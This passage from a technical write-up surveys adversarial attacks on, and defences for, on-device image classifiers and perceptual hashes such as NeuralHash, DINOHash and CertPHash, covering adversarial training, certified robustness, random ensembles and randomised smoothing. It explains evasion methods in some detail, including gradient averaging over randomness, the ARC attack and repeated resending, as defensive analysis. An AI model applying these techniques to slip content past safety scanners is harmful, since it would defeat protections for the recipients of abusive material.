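Using fewer variants makes collecting them easier. Shumailov and colleagues suggest several dozen families for a mass-market product, with one key each. With 36 families of equal size, an attacker with 25 randomly chosen devices would have a 51% chance of holding the recipient's model. With 100 devices, the chance would be 94%. Collecting all 36 would take about 150 devices on average. If the model came with an app, an attacker might only need to reinstall the app under new accounts. Attackers could also share their copies online.

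### The cost of having no single model

Training one separate copy took Zhang and colleagues about 3,800 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, and each copy needed 78 MB of storage. Making a copy for each of a million phones would take about 120 years on one card and 78 terabytes of storage. An attractor needs no training and only 2 KB per phone, and it added 0.4 milliseconds to a calculation that took 3.5 milliseconds.

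Quality also varies between copies. The separately trained CIFAR-10 models had an average accuracy of 96.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If accuracy were normally distributed, about 23,000 of a million users would get a model less than 93.7% accurate. Rare errors are even harder to control, because repeating Apple's test of NeuralHash on 100 million pictures for a million variants would mean computing 100 trillion hashes. A perceptual hash would also need a separate list of hashes for every variant, so giving each device a different model is more practical for classifiers.

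When a user reports a false alarm, engineers need that user's model to reproduce it. They can rebuild a variant if the company has kept its key, but anyone who stole the keys could rebuild every user's model. With fork models made on the device, the company has no copy to examine.

Giving each phone a different model also makes outside inspection harder, because the company can't promise, as Apple did, that everyone gets the same copy. A user can't easily tell whether their copy varies only at random or was changed to detect something else.

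These designs were laboratory prototypes. Shumailov and colleagues cite a commercial precedent in pay television, where some makers divided their smartcards into families so that one attack wouldn't work on all of them. For neural networks, they consider it impractical to give a separate key to every unit of a product that sells for a few dollars, but reasonable to give one to each bank that buys security cameras. A camera maker could test each bank's version separately and would know who had received it.

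## Adversarial training for models small enough to ship

Giving each phone a different model protects a recipient only while the sender lacks a similar copy. Adversarial training, training a model on inputs altered to fool it, doesn't depend on secrecy. The company attacks its own model during training with full access to the weights, the same access someone would have after extracting the model, and adjusts the weights to correct the resulting mistakes.

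An adversarially trained model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design because only its weights differ. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, which are tiny processors with much less memory than a phone. The survey rated adversarial training as workable on them, but masking and obfuscation as too demanding.

### One training step by hand

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. Adversarial training first replaces each picture with the worst altered version of it:

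minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value, and ε is the limit on that change. The attacker maximises the loss and the trainer minimises it, so the objective is called minimax.

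The image check from the first section, which computes 5x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 and blurs anything above 0, can serve as an example. Its training set has a graphic picture at (0.5, 0.4) and a harmless one at (0.3, 0.5), and the limit is 0.08. The loss is the distance by which a score falls on the wrong side of 0. One step then works like this:

1. Find the worst change to each picture. The graphic picture becomes (0.42, 0.48) and scores 0.14, so the app still blurs it and the loss is 0. The harmless picture becomes (0.38, 0.42) and scores 0.06, so the app wrongly blurs it and the loss is 0.06.
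2. Calculate how fast this loss grows with each weight. The rates are the input values, 0.38 and 0.42, and the rate for the constant is 1.
3. Multiply the rates by a step size of 0.1 and subtract the results. The new score is 4.962x₁ − 2.042x₂ − 1.1.

| Picture | Score before the step | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic, unaltered | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Graphic, worst change | 0.14 | 0.004 |
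| Harmless, unaltered | −0.50 | −0.63 |
| Harmless, worst change | 0.06 | −0.07 |

After this step, no change within the limit can reverse the verdict on either picture. But the step also lowered the score of another graphic picture, at (0.40, 0.475), from 0.05 to −0.09, so the check now misses it even when it is unaltered.

The signs of a linear model's weights give the worst change exactly, but for a neural network the trainer has to search for it, usually with several steps of projected gradient descent. The search may miss it, so adversarial training by itself doesn't prove that a model is safe within the limit.

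### Why the limit must come with the result

The designer can't choose a very large limit. At a limit of 0.11, no model could protect both pictures in the example, because a picture at (0.40, 0.45) lies within 0.11 of each, and any answer the model gives for it is wrong for one of them.

Limits for real pictures are usually written as fractions of 255, because computers store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a perceptual hash to resist changes of 1/255, then tried to force false matches with larger changes. They succeeded with 0.04% of pictures at 8/255, 2.15% at 16/255 and 44.28% at 32/255. A developer could quote any of these figures for the same model, so readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing the limit.

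Other studies limit the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This number grows with the size of the picture. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 3.5 for a 64 × 64 pixel colour picture and 27.8 for a 512 × 512 one, so readers need to know the picture sizes and the scale of the pixel values to compare two ℓ2 limits.

### What a small model has to give up

A robust model needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary model does. Suppose the training set contains a second harmless picture at (0.7, 0.5). A straight line at x₂ = 0.45 separates the graphic picture from both harmless ones. With a limit of 0.08, each picture becomes a small square of possible pictures. The three squares don't overlap, but no straight line can separate the graphic one from the other two. The boundary has to bend around the graphic square, which requires more parameters.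 A network small enough for a phone may therefore have to sacrifice accuracy on ordinary pictures, robustness, or both.

Singhi and colleagues found that adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 4/255 made a detector of AI-generated pictures less accurate. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 71.1% to 64.4%, and its accuracy on pictures from DALL·E 3 fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. The detector uses a much larger network than a typical phone model, so a smaller one could lose more accuracy.

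Their figures for attacked pictures are harder to interpret because the robust detector scored 84.5% at a limit of 4/255, about 20 percentage points better than on ordinary pictures. A worst-case attack can't improve accuracy, since the attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. Either the two tests differed in some other way or the attack was weak.

Training also takes longer, since the trainer has to attack every picture. Yang and colleagues timed one pass through their training pictures on a data-centre graphics card:

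| Parameters in the model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CertPHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 105 s | 146 s | 133 s |
| 20 million | 153 s | 399 s | 360 s |
| 100 million | 185 s | 870 s | 566 s |

They consider the smallest of these models, which is somewhat larger than NeuralHash, practical for phones. Training it took 1.2 hours with the ordinary method, 6.5 hours with adversarial training and 5.9 hours with CertPHash. The two robust methods took longer mostly because they ran for about four times as many passes. The extra time is a minor expense for a company that ships a model to millions of phones.

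### Shrinking a robust model

A company can also train a large robust model and distil it into a small one. In robust distillation, the small model sees the worst altered version of each picture, but must still reproduce the large model's output for the unaltered picture:

minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of the distance between S_θ(x + δ) and T(x) ]

Training a small model only to copy the outputs of a robust large model may not make it robust. The small models that Qian and colleagues distilled this way still failed against most white-box attacks.

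Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, can undo robust training. In the example above, training changed the numbers 5, −2 and −1 to 4.962, −2.042 and −1.1. Rounding these to the nearest half restores the original model, which fails on the altered harmless picture. Phones normally use much finer rounding, such as 256 levels per weight, but a robust model may also depend on small margins.

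Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant. Removing the weight on x₂ from the trained example leaves 4.962x₁ − 1.1, which blurs the harmless picture even without an attack. If the company then retrains the remaining weights, it could reach 5x₁ − 2, which classifies both original pictures correctly under every change of up to 0.08. Pruning can therefore preserve robustness if the company continues adversarial training afterwards. The company should also test attacks on the final compressed file, because testing the full-precision model doesn't cover the version on users' phones.

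### How DINOHash avoids giving every picture the same code

Adversarial training is less straightforward for a perceptual hash than for a classifier, because a picture has no naturally correct hash. Singhi and colleagues first trained DINOHash to give an altered picture the same hash as the original. The model learned to give every picture the same hash, which makes evasion impossible but is useless because all pictures match.

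To keep the codes of different pictures distinct during adversarial training, one method uses a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The new model has to reproduce the frozen model's code for the original picture, even when it sees an altered version. This is the same idea as robust distillation, except that both models are the same size. A second loss term, with a weight of 500, keeps the codes of unaltered pictures close to the frozen model's.

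The model in the workshop paper *DINOHash* was trained for 20,000 steps with 256 images per step, and adversarial perturbations were limited to 8/255. The attack took ten gradient steps per image, so the attacks alone required about 51 million gradient calculations. According to the paper, the model is available on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, so anyone can obtain the weights without extracting them.

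Singhi and colleagues claim that adversarial training makes attacks extremely difficult, even for someone who has the weights. In their test, DINOHash scored 62.0% when changes were limited to 4/255 and 64.8% when they were limited to 8/255, while NeuralHash scored almost zero. They don't define the score. It also should not rise with the limit, since an attacker allowed larger changes can still use the smaller ones. If the score is the share of hash bits left unchanged, the attack changed more than a third of DINOHash's bits, enough to evade many matching rules.

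They also believe that hashes are naturally harder to attack than classifiers. To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to make one wrong answer score higher than the right one, but to make a hash look unrelated to the original, he has to flip about half of its bits. They report that longer hashes resisted attacks better. The attacks on NeuralHash described earlier show that this difficulty alone doesn't protect a hash.

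Singhi and colleagues describe their method as the first adversarial training for perceptual hashes, but similar work already existed. In *ARIA*, Andriushchenko (2022) trained image fingerprints against small alterations, which took about twice as long as ordinary training. The robust fingerprints found the right original for 85.1% of attacked pictures, compared with 0.0% for an earlier system. Robustness didn't reduce performance on pictures that were edited but not attacked, where the figures were 91.6% and 80.1%. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training also improved CLIP as a measure of how similar two pictures look.

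### What CertPHash proves

CertPHash tries to prove that no alteration within the limit can succeed, a guarantee called certified robustness. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates the range of possible results after each layer of the network. For the original image check and a limit of 0.08, the graphic picture's x₁ lies between 0.42 and 0.58 and its x₂ between 0.32 and 0.48. The score must then lie between 0.14 and 1.26, so the app always blurs the picture.

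These ranges become too wide as they pass through several layers. For example, if two parts of a network both output x₁ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two ranges separately gives −0.16 to 0.16. This method may therefore fail to prove that an ordinary network is robust even when it is. Yang and colleagues use a tighter version and train the network so that the ranges stay narrow.

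Their model learns to imitate the codes of an existing hash, such as PhotoDNA. The loss has three parts:

- The evasion part is an upper bound on how far an attacker can move a picture's code from the correct one.
- The collision part penalises two different pictures if an attacker might be able to bring their codes within matching distance.
- The functionality part keeps the ranges narrow early in training, while the limit gradually rises from zero.

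The table shows the share of photographs for which evasion was proven impossible. The model had 3 million parameters, and the photographs measured 64 × 64 pixels.

| Training | Changes up to 1/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.40% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 99.96% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash, limit 1/255 | 100% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
| CertPHash, limit 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

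The 0.01% for adversarial training is the share of photographs for which a proof was available, and attacks may fail on others too. Yang and colleagues therefore also ran real attacks, with changes slightly larger than 8/255. These evaded the ordinary model for 89.24% of photographs, the adversarially trained one for 68.80%, and CertPHash for 1.01%. In this experiment, adversarial training alone gave a phone-sized model rather little protection against changes just above its limit.

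The evidence on forced collisions is weaker. Yang and colleagues proved that 95.41% of test pictures could not collide with one another, but only for small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits and a four-layer network. Their method could not handle the larger model. In real attacks on photographs, CertPHash reduced successful collisions from 89.75% to 18.69%, and adversarial training did nearly as well, at 21.73%.

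CertPHash also recognised ordinary edited copies well, averaging 0.98 across 16 kinds of edit, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.84 for NeuralHash. The score is the probability that an edited copy looks closer to its original than an unrelated picture does. Part of CertPHash's advantage comes from training on random edits. A score of 0.98 also doesn't show whether false matches are rare enough for a list of a million hashes.

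### DINOHash and CertPHash against larger changes

*Double Down on Defense*, an August 2026 preprint by Sun, Kim and colleagues, tested both hashes independently. It proposes a defence called DualShield, but first measured how eight hashes performed without it. The attacker had the weights and used projected gradient descent. An attack succeeded if it changed more than 20% of the hash, so the altered picture no longer matched the original. The budgets are ℓ2 norms of the change to a 512 × 512 pixel picture, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

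| Hash, without DualShield | Evasion at budget 40 | At 90 | At 180 | Unrelated pairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DINOHash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CertPHash imitating PhotoDNA | 82.7% | 100% | 100% | 5.9% |
| CertPHash imitating PDQ | 84.7% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over the three budgets, attacks succeeded about 94% of the time against the PhotoDNA version of CertPHash and 95% against the PDQ version. DINOHash did no better than NeuralHash, which had no adversarial training.

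These results don't contradict the proofs, because all three budgets exceed the limit of 8/255. A budget of 40 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 11.5/255, and the larger budgets are equivalent to changes of about 26/255 and 52/255. The alterations are also easy to see. For DINOHash, the average structural similarity to the original was 0.625 at the smallest budget and 0.17 at the largest. The attacks used nearly the whole budget, so the study doesn't show how much smaller a successful alteration could have been.

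Sun and colleagues calculated an average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.2968 for the PhotoDNA version and 0.1282 for the PDQ version. They give these radii in the coordinates of the model's normalised input, but give the attack budgets for the full picture. If the radii also applied to the full picture, the smallest budget would be about 135 times the larger radius. If they applied to a 64 × 64 input instead, the larger radius would correspond to about 2.4 on the full picture, which has eight times as many pixels along each side, and the smallest budget would still be about 17 times as large. Either way, the proof covers only a tiny part of the range that the attacks explored.

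The matching rules also differed. Yang and colleagues let PDQ hashes differ in up to 90 of 256 bits, or 35%, while Sun and colleagues allowed a difference of 20% for every hash. A stricter rule makes evasion easier, so CertPHash might have done better under its own rule.

A stricter rule should also reduce false matches, but the PDQ version still matched every pair of unrelated pictures. This may be because Yang and colleagues trained their PDQ model on handwritten digits, while Sun and colleagues tested it on photographs. The hash would flag every picture on a phone, so its resistance to evasion has no practical value. The PhotoDNA version's false-match rate of 5.9% is also far too high, because with a million hashes on the list, an innocent picture would match about 59,000 of them on average. A designer should judge an evasion rate only alongside the collision rate measured under the same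 matching rule.

Both versions of CertPHash resisted every attack by attackers who lacked the weights and could make up to 1,500 queries. Averaged over the three budgets, such attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time against DINOHash and 35.2% against NeuralHash. This makes CertPHash more attractive for a server than for a phone, as long as its false matches can be reduced.

### Changes outside the trained limit

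Researchers limit attacks to small changes because people hardly notice them, but an outside sender doesn't have to stay within those limits. He may accept visible noise, a thick border or a large caption if the recipient can still recognise the picture. Someone forcing a false match has less freedom if the picture must look innocent enough for the victim to save it.

Everyday edits also exceed the limit. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change a pixel at the edge of a black shape on a white background by 255/255, about 32 times a limit of 8/255. Training on shifted, cropped and rotated copies helps, but the proof doesn't cover these edits. CertPHash's recognition score fell to 0.84 when Yang and colleagues cropped pictures to half their width and height. The designer has to test such edits separately, at the strengths a sender would use.

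Adversarial training doesn't help a perceptual hash recognize pictures that aren't on its list, and it only teaches a classifier to give the same answer for a training picture and slightly altered versions of it. If the classifier wrongly passes an unfamiliar kind of graphic picture, adversarial training may make it pass altered versions too. An attacker with the extracted model can run thousands of unaltered pictures through it and send the ones it misses.

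## Random and ensemble inference when the attacker holds the weights

An adversarially trained model still gives the same answer every time it sees a picture, so an attacker with a copy knows in advance whether his picture will pass on the recipient's phone. A designer can try to make attacks harder by having several models decide together, or by leaving part of the decision to chance. People often confuse three ways of doing this, which leave an attacker with the weights in quite different positions:

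| Method | What the phone does | What an outside sender with the weights still doesn't know | Runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Runs several models and averages their scores | Nothing | One for each model |
| Random selection | Stores several models and picks one for each picture | Which model the phone will pick | One |
| Input noise | Adds random numbers to the pixel values before running the model | The random numbers, though he knows how the phone draws them | One for each noisy copy |

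An ensemble that averages its models' scores involves no randomness, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the average just as he would for a single larger model. He may still need to make larger changes to the input if the models have different weaknesses, but defences based on this idea have a poor record. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) lists three that trained the models to differ, all of which researchers later broke with stronger attacks.

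### How averaging gradients answers a random defence

When the phone uses chance, an outside sender can't know which random numbers it will draw, but he can read in the software how it draws them. He therefore looks for an alteration that works for most draws:

maximise over δ: the average, over the random numbers r, of L(f_θ(x + δ, r), y)

Apart from r, the symbols mean the same as in the formula for adversarial training, with δ as the alteration. The attacker estimates the gradient of this average by running the model on his own computer with many values of r and averaging the gradients. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

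Suppose raising one pixel value increases the loss at an average rate of 1, but the randomness adds or subtracts 9 with equal probability. A single gradient is then either 10 or −8, so it has the wrong sign half the time. Averaging gradients over n independent random draws gives a typical error of 9/√n. With 100 draws the error is 0.9, and the average has the right sign about 87% of the time. With 400 draws it has the right sign about 99% of the time. The randomness therefore makes the attack take more computing time, but an attacker who holds the weights has plenty of it.

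Randomness adds no protection to an age check that runs on the user's own phone, because the user controls the software that draws the random numbers. He can make it return the same numbers every time and attack the resulting fixed model, or try different numbers until his picture passes. Dbouk and Shanbhag explicitly assume that no attacker can tamper with the random choice, which is reasonable when the attacker only sends inputs from outside, but not when he owns the device.

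The recipient's phone has to draw numbers nobody can predict, even against an outside sender. If an app seeds its random number generator with the same value on every phone, the sender can reproduce the sequence. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, recommend a new random key for each picture.

They tested three defences. One averages the model's predictions over 30 random crops of the picture, and another takes a majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies. The third, their own, adds noise once and then reduces the number of colours or smooths the picture.

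Noise helped considerably against attackers who had the network but didn't know about the defence. On ImageNet, a MobileNet network classified 2.8% of attacked pictures correctly without a defence and 67.8% with noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 69.7% to 64%. Also reducing the colours raised accuracy on attacked pictures only slightly, to 68.0%.

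Attackers who knew the defence and, where the method required it, averaged over its randomness defeated all three. The randomness only slowed them down and forced them to make larger changes to the pictures. They needed fewer than 20 steps without it to make the model assign a probability of 0.8 to the label they wanted, but between 20 and 140 steps to reach 0.6 with it. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this could be enough protection where an attacker has little time or can make only small changes. A hundred extra steps hardly matter to someone who sends pictures through a messaging app, because he can prepare them days ahead.

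### Why random selection looked stronger than it was

Random selection is attractive for phones because the phone runs only one model per picture, although it must store them all. It also has some theoretical support. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) uses game theory to argue for choosing at random between classifiers, and reports large gains in experiments. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example in which every attack on a randomised classifier fails half the time.

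Two small image checks illustrate both the advantage and the difficulty of measuring it. Model A computes 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 and model B computes −2x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.5. The phone picks one model with equal probability and blurs the picture if the score is above 0. A graphic picture with features (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 on both models, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), a standard choice for a yes-or-no classifier.

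| Change to x₁ and x₂ | Score on A | Score on B | Average loss | Chance of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0% |
| −0.1 and −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0% |
| −0.1 and +0.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 50% |
| +0.1 and −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.52 | 50% |

No change within the limit fools both models, so the attacker can't do better than 50%. But testers usually evaluate such a defence by maximising the average loss, which leads to the change of −0.1 and −0.1. That change brings both models closer to a mistake without fooling either, so they would report a success rate of 0% when the true figure is 50%. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that an attack on the average of several models can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also showed that finding the best attack on many models is computationally hard in general.

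In this example, the designer would do better to average the two scores. The average is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and no change within the limit can bring it below 0.3. Averaging takes two runs instead of one, and real models trained for the same task share more of their weaknesses than A and B do.

Dbouk and Shanbhag built an attack, ARC, that avoids the problem with the average loss:

1. It starts with the model that the defender picks most often and looks for the shortest change that fools it.
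2. It takes the next model, adds enough of a push to fool that one too, and scales the result to fit the limit.
3. It keeps the new change only if it doesn't raise the defender's average accuracy, and then moves on to the next model.

For neural networks, ARC repeats this in small steps. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC finds a successful change whenever one exists for linear models that all classify the original picture correctly. They also prove that the usual attack can miss such a change.

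They then re-tested the defence from *Randomization matters*, which pairs an adversarially trained model with a second model trained on pictures altered to fool the first. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that each defence classified correctly. The limit was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

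| Dataset and network | One adversarially trained model | Random pair, usual attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The random pair looked 10 to 15 percentage points better than the single model under the usual attack, but was 1.5 to 5 points worse under ARC. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the defender used each model on CIFAR-10, always using the adversarially trained one worked best against ARC. Shipping the pair instead of the single model would have doubled the storage and weakened the defence.

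Running the usual attack for longer wouldn't have revealed this. When Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted it from ten random points and kept the result with the highest average loss, the measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 61.1% to 63.0%. A picture with a higher average loss doesn't necessarily fool more of the models.

They also tested three models trained to have different weaknesses. Each classified about 87% of the pictures correctly under attacks aimed at either of the other two, but almost none under attacks aimed at it. When one of the three was chosen at random, accuracy was 43.4% under the usual attack and 14.9% under ARC. Low transfer of attacks between models, which protects a recipient when each device has a different model, is therefore not enough when every phone holds all the models.

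### Random defences that rely on keys or several resolutions

In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) trained four image classifiers, each on pictures whose pixels they had shuffled with a different secret key. To classify a picture, the system shuffles it with each key, runs all four models, and averages the results of at least three randomly chosen models.

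AutoAttack is a standard set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. Against it on CIFAR-10, averaging all four models gave an accuracy of 1.54%, and adding the random choice raised this to 76.29%. Almost all of the gain came against the black-box attack, which repeatedly tries a change and keeps it if the model's output moves closer to an error. With random selection, the output also varies by chance, so the attack can't easily tell whether a change has helped.

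The white-box attacks left accuracy at about 98%, the same as on ordinary pictures, with or without the random choice. They failed because Iijima and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know the keys. A phone would need the keys to shuffle each picture, so an attacker could extract them along with the weights. Choosing at least three of the four models allows only five combinations, so the attacker could compute the exact average of the gradients over all of them. The researchers did not test such an attack. The phone would also have to run four large models for every picture.

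Hidden random choices make more sense on a server. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) describes an ensemble in which these choices work like a cryptographic key. The company running the server splits the categories into two groups at random, trains a classifier to tell the groups apart, and repeats this many times. Each category gets a codeword that records its group in every split. The server compares the classifiers' answers for a picture with the codewords and declines to answer if none is close enough. An attacker who doesn't know the splits can't tell which codeword to aim for.

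The proof covers an attacker who sends one batch of queries chosen in advance, and it depends on an assumption that Shi and colleagues support with experiments but do not prove. Shipping the model would reveal the codewords and end the guarantee. The design also suits content checks poorly, because its secrecy comes from how the company groups the categories other than the picture's own and the one the attacker wants. A check that only separates graphic pictures from harmless ones has no other categories to group.

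In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan present a more recent defence, which feeds a network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. They evaluated it with AutoAttack, including the version for models that use randomness, but it failed a re-test.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the models with the released code and attacked 100 pictures from each dataset at a limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as they improved the attack:

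| Attack | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, built on a version that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more random draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%. The largest drop came from replacing the unusual rule for combining the layers, which had hidden useful gradients from the attacker. Averaging over the randomness lowered accuracy by another five points.

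The first version of the re-test reported almost no robustness, but a bug had let the changes exceed the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reported that they exceeded it by up to 20 times and argued that some robustness remained under a correct attack. It added that the successful alterations often made the picture look like the wrong category to people too. The table uses figures from the corrected version. The corrected accuracy of 11% is much closer to the first version's result than to the original 62%.

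### What a second attempt is worth

A fixed model that blurs a picture will blur it again if the sender resends the same file. If the phone draws new random numbers each time, every attempt is a new chance. Suppose an altered picture evades the check on 20% of draws. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% after three attempts, 67% after five and 89% after ten. An attacker with the weights can also estimate the chance for each picture beforehand by running the check on it a thousand times on his own computer, and then send the picture most likely to succeed.

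Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defences against white-box attackers should avoid randomness where possible. They found that removing it made defences easier to test without weakening any that were truly robust.

The phone could calculate the random numbers from the picture and a secret key stored on that phone, so that the same file always gets the same answer, but the sender can change one pixel to get a new draw. Limiting the number of attempts works better. If a messaging app stops accepting pictures from a stranger after blurring three of them, the sender's chance stays at 49%, unless he opens new accounts.

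### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing removes most of this luck by taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of the picture. Suppose an altered picture gets past the check on 45% of its noisy copies. The sender would succeed 45% of the time if the phone classified a single noisy copy, but less than once in 1,000 attempts if it took a majority vote over 1,000 copies.

The vote also gives a provable bound on small changes. The phone adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning answer, no alteration with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the majority:

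R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. For example, Φ(2) is about 0.977, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The formula can be derived from a straight decision boundary. If a picture is 0.5 away from the boundary and σ is 0.25, the noise must move it two standard deviations towards the boundary to cross it. This happens to 2.3% of noisy copies, and the other 97.7% get the original answer. Working backwards, a vote share of 97.7% implies a distance of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. A neural network's boundary isn't straight, but the proof shows that a straight one is the worst case for a given vote share.

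The phone can't test all possible noisy copies, so it has to estimate p from a sample. Suppose all n votes agree. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. For 99.9% confidence, the phone uses the value of p at which pⁿ = 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/n). The table gives the results for σ = 0.25 and a model that takes 10 milliseconds per run:

| Votes, all for the same answer | Lower bound on p | Certified radius R | Time |
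|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.375 | 1 second |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 10 seconds |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 | 100 seconds |

Going from 100 to 1,000 votes takes ten times the computation and increases the radius by about 64%. A server can run the copies in parallel, but running them on a phone for every incoming picture would keep the recipient waiting and drain the battery.

The radius is also small compared with the changes a sender can make. A change with a norm of 0.62, spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel colour picture, alters each value by only 0.4/255. More noise would increase the radius if the votes stayed unanimous, but it also hides detail, so the company has to train the model on noisy pictures and usually accept lower accuracy on ordinary ones. Sharad and colleagues also describe an attack that makes the classifier certify the wrong answer, using changes that exceed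 the certified limit but still look harmless to people.

Unlike the other random defences, smoothing has a guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows the weights and the noise level, as long as he can't predict or control the noise.

### DualShield

Sun and colleagues, whose measurements of DINOHash and CertPHash appeared earlier, applied smoothing to perceptual hashes. Their defence, DualShield, leaves the hash model unchanged and works in two stages:

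1. Before a platform publishes a picture, it alters the picture so that later copies will match it more reliably. It takes 200 gradient steps, changes each colour value by at most 16/255, and stores the altered version as the reference.
2. When someone uploads a picture, the platform adds fresh noise to both the upload and the reference, compares their hashes, and repeats this. It uses 100 noisy pairs to choose an answer and another 5,000 to calculate the certified radius.

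Averaged over eight hashes and three attack budgets, white-box evasion succeeded 98.6% of the time without the defence, 43.8% with smoothing alone and 11.8% with both stages. The results for NeuralHash depend heavily on the budget:

| Defence for NeuralHash | Budget 40 | Budget 90 | Budget 180 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Smoothing | 43.7% | 76.0% | 94.3% | 71.3% |
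| Smoothing and altered references | 0% | 1.7% | 60.0% | 20.6% |

The alterations are very noticeable at the largest budget, so the results at 40 and 90 are probably more relevant to most senders. The averages over eight hashes are somewhat too favorable because they include the version of CertPHash that matched every pair of unrelated pictures and so will almost never miss a copy. Without it, the average with both stages is 13.5%.

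Most of the benefit for NeuralHash comes from altering the references, which a platform can do only if it controls a picture before anyone else has it. This works for a photo agency that wants to find copies of its own pictures, but not for abuse material or other pictures already in circulation, because the attacker can start from an unaltered copy. For Apple's planned system, the more relevant figure would have been the 71.3% for smoothing alone.

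The alterations can also be visible, although Sun and colleagues describe them as imperceptible. The average structural similarity between the original and the altered reference was 0.99 for the PDQ version of CertPHash, but about 0.74 for NeuralHash and 0.70 for DINOHash. The latter two scores are far lower than the 0.965 for forced NeuralHash collisions. A photographer might well refuse to publish a picture altered this much.

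The certified radii are of little use for comparing the hashes. Seven of the eight had an average radius of 0.2993, and NeuralHash had 0.2987. At the noise level of 0.10 that Sun and colleagues used, 5,000 unanimous votes give exactly 0.2993, so those seven, including the hash that matches everything, had reached the maximum for that number of votes. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 512 × 512 picture, shifts each colour value by less than a tenth of one step on the 255-step scale.

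The empirical results are more useful, but a better attack could lower them. Sun and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and 300 gradient steps. They don't report averaging the attack's gradients over the smoothing noise, although they do average over noise when they alter the references. They tested only evasion, not forced collisions. Accidental matches between unrelated pictures stayed about as rare as before for most hashes, but that doesn't show how the defence would handle a picture made to match one.

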